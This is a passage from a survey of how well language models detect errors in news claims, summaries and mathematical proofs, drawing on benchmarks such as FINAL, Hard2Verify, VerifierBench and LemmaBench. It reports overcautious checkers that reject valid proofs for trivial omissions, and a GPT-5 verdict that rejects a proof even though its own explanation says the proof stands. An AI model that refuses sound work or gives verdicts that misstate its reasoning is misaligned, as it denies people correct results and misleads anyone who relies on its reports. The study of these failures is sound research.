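| GPT-5.2 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.06 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.44 |

Without search, seven of the eight models had an error above 1 on the true claims, so they would have done better by always answering "not enough information". Their errors on false claims were much smaller. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the false claims almost perfectly but was badly wrong about the true ones, which suggests that it tended to rate claims as false whether or not they were true.

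Search reduced the error on true claims for all eight models, but increased the error on false claims for five of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4. Opus 4.6 improved on both kinds of claim. Search apparently made those five models more likely to accept claims in general, which removed many false alarms but added some missed errors.

One reason for the imbalance may be that a checker can often reject a false claim without knowing anything about the event. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a model judged invented false claims about events after its cutoff and gave the basis for each verdict. For 122 of the 240 claims in the main study, it cited general knowledge, for example that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips. It cited specific facts from training for one claim and no reliable basis for 108. The model's reports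 of its own reasoning may be inaccurate, but they suggest how it could reject a claim as implausible. General knowledge helps much less in confirming a true claim, because many plausible things never happen. It can even count against a true claim that is surprising, such as a report that a president has been captured.

The benchmark may contribute to the imbalance. Fact-checkers rarely publish reviews of true claims, so Rothermel and colleagues had models rewrite false claims into correct ones. The true claims therefore cover the same subjects as misinformation and often keep the same pictures, which might make a model more likely to judge them false even if it had the relevant facts. Missing knowledge still seems to matter, because the models' errors rose after their knowledge cutoffs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall error rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7.

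Telling a model to verify what it reads cannot give it the facts it lacks. *FutureBench* (2026) gave models passages about events after their cutoffs, some with a false answer planted in them, and asked questions about the events. The task was to answer questions rather than check for errors, but one version of the prompt told the models to verify the passage. With that prompt, GPT-5.1 still repeated more than 91% of the planted answers. Claude 3.7 repeated fewer, but in the 247 cases where it stopped repeating the planted answer, it abstained 243 times and answered correctly only four times. It also abstained more often when the passage was true, and its accuracy on those passages fell from 72% to 56%.

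Models also misjudge where their knowledge ends. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compared models' actual knowledge of successive quarters with the knowledge they claimed. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it continued to claim knowledge for seven more quarters. GPT-5 had considerably more knowledge than it claimed. A checker like Llama would judge claims about a period it has no knowledge of, and one like GPT-5 might abstain on claims it could have judged.

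### Rarely mentioned entities

A fact can also be missing because few people have written about it. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) had three small models judge short claims from nine datasets. One dataset sorts its subjects by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. The researchers measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing would give an ROC-AUC of 50%.

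| | From memory | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 72.2% | 78.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 69.1% | 76.5% |

Search helped all three small models, though less than one might expect. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 84.0% from memory, more than any of the small models with search. These averages combine popular and obscure subjects.

Rarity most clearly affected a simpler method, which treats the probability a model assigns to a claim's words as a sign that the claim is true. This method failed on the rarest subjects and did better on more popular ones. Asking the model for its judgment worked better on the rare subjects. A small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, trained on other claims from the same dataset, did best at every level of popularity. Like the circuits behind abstention, this result suggests that the model contains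 information not fully reflected in its written verdict. However, ROC-AUC measures how well a method ranks claims without setting a threshold, so it cannot show whether rare subjects lead to more false alarms or more missed errors.

Search is less able to confirm claims about obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on model-written encyclopedias, checked 20,092 claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. The share of claims that the evidence confirmed fell from 94% to 56% as the subjects became more obscure. The share it contradicted stayed below 2%, and nearly all the rest were unverifiable. *LLMPEDIA* concludes that the model does not make more false statements about obscure subjects and that outside evidence does not cover what it knows. But the unverifiable claims could include many false ones that no available page contradicts. Flagging them all as errors would therefore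 raise many false alarms if the paper is right, while accepting them all would miss errors if it is wrong.

### GPT-4's missed errors in 2024

In an earlier benchmark, models were too lenient when checking responses for errors. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a set of 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B in which experts had marked the errors. In one of its three tasks, which depends on stored knowledge, the responding model has to answer a factual question, or call it unanswerable if it contains a factual mistake. A second model then checks the response without access to any sources.

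About 62% of GPT-4's responses to this task contained an error. Two versions of GPT-4 caught 11.5% and 12.6% of these errors, and Claude 3 Opus caught 26.4%. Human experts caught 86.4% in a sample of 35 responses. When GPT-4 reported an error, it was usually right, with a precision of 80% for the older version and 88% for the newer. Llama 2 13B caught 81% of the errors, but its precision was 62%, no better than flagging responses at random.

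GPT-4 may have missed errors in its own answers because it still lacked the facts it had lacked when answering. It caught 45% and 62% of the errors in Llama 2's responses, which fits this explanation, though Llama 2 may have made more obvious mistakes. But in another of the three tasks, GPT-4 had to say whether a supplied text supported each part of a claim, and the checker could see that text too. The two versions of GPT-4 caught an even smaller share of the errors in those responses, 6.8% and 11.9%, so something other than missing facts must have made them lenient.

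On references and news claims from 2026, most models fail in the other direction, and false alarms are the larger problem. This doesn't prove that newer models are more likely to flag errors in general, because the newer tests deliberately use material from outside the models' training data. In ReaLMistake, models checked answers to questions based on Wikipedia, largely about subjects within their training data.

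### A true fact that the source does not contain

A model checking a summary should judge it against the source text, not its own knowledge of the world. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called FINAL to test this kind of checking. Of its 1,405 summaries, each paired with its source text, 1,121 contain at least one error, meaning information that the source does not support. The benchmark has 2,131 errors in total.

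Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) listed the errors in their own words. GPT-4o then matched each list with the human annotators' list. In a comparison with matches made by people, its matching had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

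Claude did best with an F1 of 0.67. It missed about a third of the errors, and about a third of its reports were wrong. (The scoring counts a repeated report of the same error as wrong, so the share of invented errors is somewhat lower.)

Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted 150 missed errors from each model into four classes, which they illustrate with an article about a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid and returned samples to Earth. In the first class, a summary adds a true claim that is not in the article, such as that the asteroid was Ryugu. In the second, it adds a false claim, such as that the asteroid was Bennu. In the third, it alters a detail, for example by writing that the craft "will return" the samples. In the fourth, it combines details wrongly, for example by calling the research "groundbreaking" when the article uses that word for the mission.

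True additions like Ryugu were the most common missed error in all four models. For GPT-4o, they made up 102 of the 150, compared with 17 false additions. The researchers suspected that the model accepts such facts because they match its stored knowledge. The count can't establish that, since true additions might be missed most often simply because they are common in the summaries. Two further tests examined the explanation directly.

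The first test measured GPT-4o's knowledge of the added facts that it had failed to flag as errors. For each one, an annotator wrote a question to which the added fact was the answer, and GPT-4o judged whether that answer was correct. The researchers repeated this ten times with the options in each order and averaged the probabilities. For the true additions, most of the averages were close to 1, so GPT-4o generally judged the facts to be correct. This doesn't show that its confidence in the facts caused it to miss the errors. The test also covered only errors that GPT-4o had missed. If it was just as confident in the true additions that it caught, that confidence could not explain why it missed some and caught others.

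In the second test, annotators replaced the true fact with a similar false one, such as a different British city in place of London. The models now detected 88.1% of the errors. This is stronger evidence because the annotators changed the suspected cause and the result changed too. Neither version of the fact is in the source, so a checker that only compared the summary with the source should detect both about equally often. The large difference suggests that the models were also comparing the summary with what they had learned in training.

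The swap leaves some other explanations open. The researchers selected these errors because the models had missed them, but a model's output can vary between runs, so the models might have caught some of the errors on a second reading of the unchanged summary. The paper reports no repeat run, so it is unclear how much of the 88.1% comes from the swap. A false replacement might also contradict other details in the source. If an article mentions Northumbria Police, for example, a summary that moves the crime to Bristol looks wrong even to a reader who knows nothing else about the case. The model would then be detecting a contradiction with the source rather than with its own knowledge.

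The swap also does not show how the knowledge affects the model's checking. The model might fail to notice that the source lacks the fact, or it might notice and decide that a true addition is harmless. In the second case, it would be mistaken about what counts as an error, which a clearer instruction might prevent. The model may also have flagged some swaps correctly but for the wrong reason, because the replacement was false and not because the source did not mention it.

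### False alarms on summaries

The false alarms in FINAL have different causes. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 100 from each model and found five kinds, which they illustrate with the same asteroid article:

- **Missed deduction:** the source implies the fact, but the model does not draw the conclusion. One report objected that the article never calls Hayabusa2 Japanese, although the article describes "a Japanese spacecraft" and then refers to it as the Hayabusa2 probe.
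- **Omission:** the model reports something that the summary leaves out, such as praise for the mission.
- **Overlooked information:** the source states the fact outright and the model misses it.
- **Overly literal reading:** the model objects to a harmless change of wording, such as "spacecraft" for "probe".
- **Invented:** the model objects to something that neither text contains. One report claimed that the summary implied a recent landing.

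Missed deductions and omissions were the most common kinds of false alarm. A missed deduction is a failure of reasoning. Omissions are harder to explain, because the prompt told the models to look only for facts in the summary that could not be verified from the source. Summaries leave things out by design, so a model that reports omissions can find an "error" in almost any summary. A model can raise any of the five kinds of false alarm without lacking a fact about the world, so in this benchmark stored knowledge helps explain only the missed errors.

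### How the prompt changed the results

Peisakhovsky and colleagues also compared several ways of asking for the errors. These are averages over the four models:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Request with worked examples | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Splitting the summary into single facts first | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
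| Asking first whether there is any error | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Step-by-step reasoning worked best overall, better than having the model check one fact at a time. In the last method, the model listed errors only if it had first judged the summary inconsistent with its source. This avoided many false alarms but missed too many flawed summaries. The models were less likely to report a problem when asked for a yes-or-no verdict than when asked to list errors, even when the researchers counted any listed error as a "yes".

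The last comparison used only summaries in which the annotators had found errors. In one version of the prompt, the researchers told the models that errors were present and removed the option of replying "None". GPT-4o's recall rose from 0.51 to 0.55, but its precision fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Gemini's precision fell from 0.72 to 0.64 with no gain in recall, and Llama's results were similar. Claude's did not change. Although the hint was always true, it mostly led the models to add false reports. Other prompts that suggest an error can also lead models to report errors in correct material.

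### Errors hidden in "correct" labels

FINAL's summaries came from an earlier dataset, DeFacto, which labelled 500 of them as consistent with their sources. While adapting the data, Peisakhovsky and colleagues noticed that DeFacto's human annotators had overlooked many errors. They prompted GPT-4o to list as many possible errors as it could, then decided themselves which were real. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. They found real errors in 128 of the 500 "consistent" summaries, and could not settle whether a suggested error was real in another 88. They removed both groups from the 500, which left 284 as examples of correct summaries.

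Labels like these can make a good checker look unreliable. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct summaries and catches 60% of flawed ones. If the other 372 summaries are all correct, it will flag about 19 of them and 77 of the 128 with hidden errors. Anyone who trusted the original labels would count all 96 as false alarms, a rate of 19% instead of 5%. If the checker caught every hidden error, its apparent false-alarm rate would rise to 29%. Researchers therefore need to examine the reported errors, as Peisakhovsky and colleagues did for the false alarms they classified, before concluding that a model invents errors.

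The corrected labels are better but still incomplete. Errors that both the original annotators and GPT-4o overlooked remain in the "correct" summaries, and if another model finds one, it is scored as a false alarm. GPT-4o may also have an advantage on the benchmark, since it proposed many of the errors it later had to find. When two people independently reviewed its suggestions for 150 summaries, they agreed on 88% of them, so even careful readers sometimes differ about what counts as an error.

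Labels can be wrong in the other direction too. An audit of the reference benchmark by Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found 27 real papers labelled as fabricated. Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them and Opus 4.7 had flagged eight. Under the old labels, each of those false alarms would have counted as a correctly detected fabrication.

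## Faulty steps in long chains of checking

A model can have every fact it needs and still reach a wrong verdict because it reasons badly. Some of the false alarms on summaries occurred because a model failed to draw a simple conclusion from the source. Mathematical proofs are good for studying such mistakes because a proof contains most of what a checker needs and experts can identify its wrong steps.

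### Premises, inferences and reuse

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record of errors in a model's written reasoning. The record covers unsupported premises, such as a number that is not in the source, invalid inferences, such as a wrong multiplication, and reuse, where a later step depends on one of these mistakes. It also includes whether the final answer contradicts the reasoning, and whether giving that answer broke a rule set in advance, such as a requirement to verify every number.

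The record describes models that answer questions, but it also fits a checker's reasoning. Suppose a model checks this proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd integer n:

1. Since n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some integer k.
2. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. One of k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is even and 4k(k + 1) is divisible by 8.

The proof is correct, but a checker might write that 0 is not divisible by 8. This premise is unsupported and false, since 0 = 8 × 0. The checker then notes that n = 1 gives n² − 1 = 0 and concludes that the theorem fails. That inference is valid, so rereading the logic would not reveal the mistake. If the checker then objects that step 3 overlooks the case k = 0, it is reusing the same premise, though this looks like a second objection to the reader.

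Another checker might make an invalid inference from true statements. For example, it might start from the fact that 4k(k + 1) is divisible by both 4 and 2, then reject step 3 because 12 is also divisible by both but not by 8. Step 3 is correct because k(k + 1) is even, and 4 times an even number is always a multiple of 8.

In both cases the verdict is consistent with the reasoning, so a search for contradictions would find nothing. The first checker needs the definition of divisibility, and the second needs to redo the step.

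Yu and colleagues apply the record to two real solutions by models. In one, the model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It gave the remainder for 1024 as 29 instead of 1 and got three more remainders wrong. It then multiplied the wrong numbers and answered 27 instead of 3. In the other, the model wrongly decided that two statements were enough to identify a number, although both meant only that its digits differ by one. No later step used this mistake. The model's final choice was wrong because it contradicted results that the model had already derived correctly.

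Unsupported premises are hard to notice when a model presents them as common knowledge. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examined eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research questions. All eight relied on at least one important claim with no justification, and the audit confirmed no invented citations. In one proof, the model stated that two probability measures from quantum field theory are equivalent and called this "a fundamental result". The claim is false, but the rest of the proof follows from it.

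To find such premises automatically, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee searched for phrases like "well-known" and had a second model judge each sentence. All five premises that the second model confirmed were genuine cases, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In most of the other proofs, Gemini had applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold, without using a phrase that the search could detect. The sample is tiny and concerns writing proofs rather than checking them, but a checker could make the same mistake by faulting a proof for breaking a rule that doesn't apply to it.

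A checker's written reasoning does not always show where it went wrong. Two members of Yu's laboratory independently labelled 48 chains of reasoning and agreed on where the first error was in 41 of them. Developers may also publish only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none, and even a full chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its verdict. Missed errors are especially hard to trace because a checker can miss an error by not mentioning it, whereas to explain a false alarm it has to write something false or irrelevant.

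### How small error rates add up

Suppose a checker examines a correct proof of n steps, wrongly flags each step with probability f, and rejects the proof if it flags any step. It passes a single step with probability 1 − f. If the flags are independent of one another, it passes all n steps with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a checker has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, independently of the others, it would reject about 18% of correct 10-step proofs, 45% of 30-step proofs and 87% of 100-step proofs. To reject no more than 5% of correct 30-step proofs, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.17% per step.

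The flags are unlikely to be independent, because the steps of a proof share notation and definitions. A checker that misreads a definition may flag every step that uses it, then check the next proof without any false alarms. When flags cluster like this, the same number of flags rejects fewer proofs. At f = 2%, a checker that flags either every step of a proof or none would reject only 2% of correct proofs, while one that never flags more than one step per proof would reject 60%. The formula also assumes that a checker never withdraws an objection, although models often revise what they have written.

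The same rule makes it easier to reach a correct verdict on a flawed proof, because flagging any step is enough to reject it, even if the error is in a different step.

### Olympiad solutions and generous checkers

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge individual steps in a solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent competition problems, and experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked justification or depended on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 158 of the 200 solutions were flawed.

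The researchers tested 29 models as checkers. These are the results for six of them. A solution counts as rejected if the checker flagged at least one of its steps.

| | Correct steps flagged | Wrong steps caught | Correct solutions rejected | Flawed solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 79% | 14% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 79% | 19% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 62% | 12% | 80% |
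| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 44% | 2% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 14% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 10% | 2% | 16% |

Weaker checkers accepted almost everything. They probably missed some errors because later steps reuse earlier ones. If a checker overlooks the first wrong step, it will tend to accept the steps that depend on it, and each of these counts as another missed error.

Pandit and colleagues looked more closely at one generous checker, Seed-OSS-36B. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved an equation at a single point and then treated it as true in general. Seed-OSS accepted the step without mentioning the generalization. In another solution, it accepted an argument by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had left out a case.

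Even GPT-5, the best checker, often rejected a solution without finding its first error. It rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it flagged was the first wrong step in only about 107 of those. In the rest, it either flagged a correct step before the error or missed the error and objected to a later step. Scoring only the verdict on each whole solution would count all 148 as successes.

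The results also allow a rough test of the compounding formula. GPT-5 flagged 5.65% of the correct steps, and the solutions had 9.3 steps on average, so by the formula it should have rejected about 42% of the correct solutions, but it rejected 14%. Correct solutions may have been shorter than average, but even with five steps the formula gives 25%. More likely, the false alarms were concentrated in flawed solutions, where a checker can detect that there is an error but attribute it to the wrong step.

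The prompt also affected the results. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the first incorrect step, or answer −1 if there was none, it rejected 20 of the 42 correct solutions. When they asked for a verdict on every step, it rejected only eight, even though it had more opportunities to raise a false alarm. Pandit and colleagues suggest that judging every step makes a model check each one more closely. Asking for "the first incorrect step" may also bias the model towards finding one.

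### Sound proofs that checkers reject

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* that some leading models reject about a fifth of the valid proofs they check in advanced mathematics. Their benchmark, VerifierBench, contains 888 proofs that models wrote for problems from university and doctoral exams, textbooks and a student contest. The researchers had a model check each candidate proof several times and removed those that were trivial to judge. Experts then marked errors as fatal if they break the argument, or recoverable if a small correction would fix them.

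One proof is meant to show that, of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that any shortest curve must be a circle and concludes that the circle is the shortest. The expert marked this step as fatal because the proof never establishes that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would make 1 the largest positive integer. Squaring any other positive integer gives a larger one, so if there were a largest, it would have to be 1. The theorem about circles is true, so a checker can't find the gap by testing the conclusion. The expert also marked an earlier mix-up over a sign convention as recoverable.

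Checkers had to judge each proof and explain their verdict. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each explanation with the expert's, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected, reason included in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
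| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when the grading also covered its reasons, with partial credit. A checker that rejects an invalid proof gets full marks for finding all the relevant errors, three-quarters for finding the main one and half even if it misses the fatal error. GPT-5.5's correct rejections earned about three-quarters of full marks on average, so the share of invalid proofs it rejected with a fully correct explanation could be well below 55%.

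Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs and most of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 rejected more of both. Kong and colleagues classified 95 of GPT-5.5's false alarms and found that 94 came from being too strict. The model had rejected proofs for leaving out routine steps or for using equivalent formulations or unusual notation. In one case, a checker rejected a valid argument about stability because the argument used a standard approximation without deriving it.

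Over-strictness may come from how a model applies its instructions rather than from faulty reasoning. The prompt told checkers to "judge conservatively" when a step was plausible but under-justified, and GPT-5.5 may have applied that instruction more strictly than the experts did. If so, it correctly identified a missing detail but misjudged whether the omission mattered.

GPT-5.5's missed errors look more like reasoning failures. Of 112 invalid proofs it accepted, 51 contained an unjustified leap, 14 an incomplete argument and only 15 a computational error. Most of these proofs therefore lacked a justification, a gap that a checker can find only by asking what each step needs. GPT-5.5 made relatively few such mistakes in its own proofs, so avoiding a mistake and noticing it in someone else's work seem to be partly different skills.

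*LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) describes a similar problem with proofs of lemmas, the intermediate results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem. The researchers had models prove lemmas from new research papers and had models judge the proofs. In February 2026, they gave proofs to three judges one step at a time and rejected a proof if any step failed. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 26.2% of the proofs, Gemini 3 Pro 15.8% and GPT-5 6.3%.

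The paper prints one of GPT-5's rejections in full. A seven-step proof mentioned in passing that one set lies inside another, which is not true in general. GPT-5 noticed the error and wrote that the main argument was correct and that the claim was "not used later", but it still marked the step as incorrect and so rejected the whole proof. The other two judges accepted it. A reader who saw only GPT-5's verdict would be misled, because its explanation shows that the proof could stand.

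In a later test on 120 lemmas from papers posted in April 2026, Peyronnet and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as both prover and judge. It accepted proofs of 49 lemmas when it judged each proof as a whole and 25 when it judged step by step. The researchers think the step-by-step method is probably too strict, but no experts reviewed these proofs, so it is unclear how many of the extra rejections were correct.

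The judges could also be too generous. In September 2025, experts reviewed a sample of 44 proofs and confirmed 67% to 83% of those the judges accepted, depending on the model. Their review did not measure false alarms, because it covered only accepted proofs.

### Why the results differ

The three benchmarks give checkers different material and define an error differently:

| | Material | Does a harmless slip count as an error? | What counts as a rejection |
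|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | Olympiad solutions | Yes, in the step that contains it | Any flagged step |
| VerifierBench | University and doctoral proofs, chosen to be hard to judge | Yes, if the expert recorded it | Any substantive error that the checker lists |
| LemmaBench | Proofs of research lemmas | Not if the proof works without it | One verdict on the whole proof, or any flagged step |

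The same verdict can therefore be right on one benchmark and wrong on another. GPT-5's objection to the unused claim was a false alarm by Peyronnet and colleagues' standard. It could have counted as a correct rejection on VerifierBench, where a proof is valid only if the experts found neither fatal nor recoverable errors. On Hard2Verify, the step would have counted as wrong because it contained a false statement.

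The difficulty of a proof also affects models differently. Kong and colleagues report separate results for 91 proofs of 31 doctoral-level problems. GPT-5.5 accepted only 53% of the valid proofs in this group, compared with 79% overall. Opus 4.8 accepted 96%, slightly more than it did overall. When a model cannot fully follow an argument, it may treat its own difficulty as a sign of an error, while another model may assume the proof is correct. Models responded to unfamiliar references in a similar way.

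On the same 91 proofs, models that were better at writing proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean identical rankings). But they also tended to accept fewer of the valid ones, with a correlation of −0.49, so some of their apparent skill at finding errors may come from a greater readiness to reject any proof. These correlations are rough because they are based on only 11 models.

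The rule for combining steps has the most direct effect, but that effect depends on how the checker works. The LemmaBench judges considered each step separately, so the success of the whole argument could not offset a minor flaw. On Hard2Verify, a checker judged all the steps in one response, so it could connect them.

Repeated checks by one model are also far from independent. Kong and colleagues trained a checker that examines each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight passes do. On 94 test proofs, the checker rejected 18.6% of the valid ones without this rule and 20.6% with it. If the passes had been independent, the rule would have raised the figure to about 81%. The passes evidently shared most of their mistakes, so passing all eight is weaker evidence that a proof is valid than passing eight independent checks would be. The rule was still worthwhile, because it raised rejections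 of invalid proofs from 77% to 85%.

### Finding and correcting mistakes since 2023

In 2023, researchers reported that language models were poor at finding mistakes in reasoning and at correcting their own. Pandit and colleagues cite several of the studies on self-correction, including *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from such models, compared with 3–15% from otherwise similar models without that training.

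Correcting errors more often does not guarantee better results. Yu and colleagues cite the same study as a sign that training can make models sound more deliberative without strengthening the behaviors that go with correct answers. A model also has to correct everything that reused the mistake. Yu and colleagues point to an experiment in which models accepted valid corrections to a step but did not always fix the final answer.

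Models have become better at finding errors. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps, while GPT-4.1, which was released earlier the same year and doesn't use a long chain of thought, caught 14%. Checking their own work can still be harder for models. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer wrong steps in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been subtler. Gemini also accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85% in GPT-5's.

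On most problems, models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. But this is a low standard, because a checker that accepted every step would match the writer's share of correct steps without detecting a single error.

### Does longer reasoning cause more hallucination?

A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but also more chances to correct one. Much of the evidence that long chains do harm is correlational. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that wrong answers often come with longer chains than right ones, and that performance often rises with length and then falls. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell steadily as its responses to competition problems got longer. Hard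 problems could explain both results, since they tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers.

A more specific risk is that a model keeps reasoning after it reaches a correct solution and then abandons it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach a correct solution long before they stop. But more checking can also help. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), researchers added the instruction "Wait, let's check everything again" to finished chains of reasoning, and both models they tested benefited. This is better evidence about the effect of checking than a comparison of long and short chains, because the researchers extended the same chains themselves.

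Yu and colleagues set out what it would take to show a trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability. An experiment would have to make one specified change, such as turning on a thinking mode, and keep everything else the same. It would then measure reasoning (R) and factual reliability (F) separately. The trade-off exists if

change in R > δ_R and change in F < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest differences that matter, chosen in advance. Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found none that met this standard. Relaxing the rules about margins and statistical uncertainty did not change the result.

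Several studies came close to a proper test of whether longer reasoning is harmful. In a comparison of 12 pairs of models, reasoning training sometimes improved factual accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Accuracy rose on two sets of factual questions in all four pairs that used worked demonstrations before reinforcement learning, but fell on one of those sets in the three pairs that used reinforcement learning alone. The training data, rewards and methods changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Another study found more hallucinations in long answers from two reasoning models than in those from selected other models, but it compared different systems. Yu and colleagues stress that the absence of a proper test does not show that longer reasoning is harmless.

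*IndustryCode* (2026) contains a possible counterexample. When the researchers turned on the thinking mode of Doubao-1.6, a ByteDance model, reasoning failures in its code fell from 11.8% to 0.8%, but hallucinations rose from 8.7% to 12.4% and misinterpretations of the problem rose from 15.0% to 30.4%. A trade-off would produce this pattern, but the result comes from one model, which was writing code rather than checking it. The rate of reasoning failures in code is also not a separate measure of reasoning ability.

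Comparing checkers gives little evidence about the effect of reasoning length. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest false-alarm rates on correct database queries. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 wrongly flagged 47% of them, while the reasoning model that DeepSeek offered through its own service flagged none. With only 15 queries, the gap could be due to chance, and even a model with no false alarms could have a true rate of up to about 20%.

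Comparisons within a single model are more useful, and in most of them longer reasoning works better, as with the step-by-step prompt that found more errors in summaries. Pandit and colleagues ran three checkers at low, medium and high reasoning effort and scored them on balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps caught. Going from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 61 to 75 and gpt-oss-20B's from 60 to 71, and improved GPT-5's by 12%. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort checks by gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful gain, so extra reasoning within one check helped more than repeating a low-effort one.

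*LSR-Ben* (2026) compared seven models with and without extended thinking on steps from logical and scientific reasoning. Thinking made them better at identifying errors, but it worked less well on reasoning by analogy, where models may overthink, according to the study.

More reasoning does not always make a model better at checking. Kong and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at its "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings. Its score for writing undergraduate-level proofs rose from 53.3 at "high" to 64.5 at "xhigh", but its checking barely changed. It accepted 78.4% of valid proofs at "high" and 78.9% at "xhigh", and it rejected 73.8% of invalid proofs at "high" and 73.3% at "xhigh".

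## Instructions that leave the task undefined

Suppose someone gives a language model an annual report and writes "Find the errors in this." Even if the model knows every relevant fact and reasons well, it has to guess what the person wants. The person hasn't said what counts as an error, whether the appendix matters or what to reply if the report is fine. If the person had asked for a translation instead, the model would have to decide whether to mention a wrong total.

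The model fills each gap with a default, which can lead to either kind of wrong verdict:

| Left open | Default that raises a false alarm | Default that misses an error |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Flagging "12 percent" because another page has "12%", when the user cares only about facts | Ignoring the inconsistency when the user is a copy editor |
| Which parts to examine | Flagging a misspelling in a quotation that has to stay as it is | Skipping an appendix with a wrong sum |
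| What to say when nothing is wrong | Listing matters of taste as errors, to have something to report | Replying "no errors" about pages the model could not read |
| Whether to check at all | Interrupting a translation to question a correct figure | Translating a wrong total without comment |

A default becomes a hallucination if the model presents it as an established rule, for example by claiming that the company's style guide forbids "12 percent" without having seen the guide.

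A model may give no sign that it had to guess. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write ten programs per task from descriptions with details missing. The programs varied more than they did with complete descriptions, but on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten did the same thing. If checking works in the same way, getting the same verdict ten times doesn't show that the instruction was clear. How a model fills in missing details can also change over time. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out, but inconsistently, and that this behavior is more likely to degrade when developers update the model.

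### What counts as an error

Before engineers build a system, they write requirements, which are statements of what it must do, and check them against quality criteria. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, gave this task to ten models. The main test used 13 requirements from a NASA competition to design a robotic device for the International Space Station. The prompt defined each criterion in a sentence. Three members of the research team had already agreed on which requirements violated which criteria, after discussing how to interpret them. These are the median rates over 100 runs of Claude Opus 4.7:

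| Criterion | What a requirement must do | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
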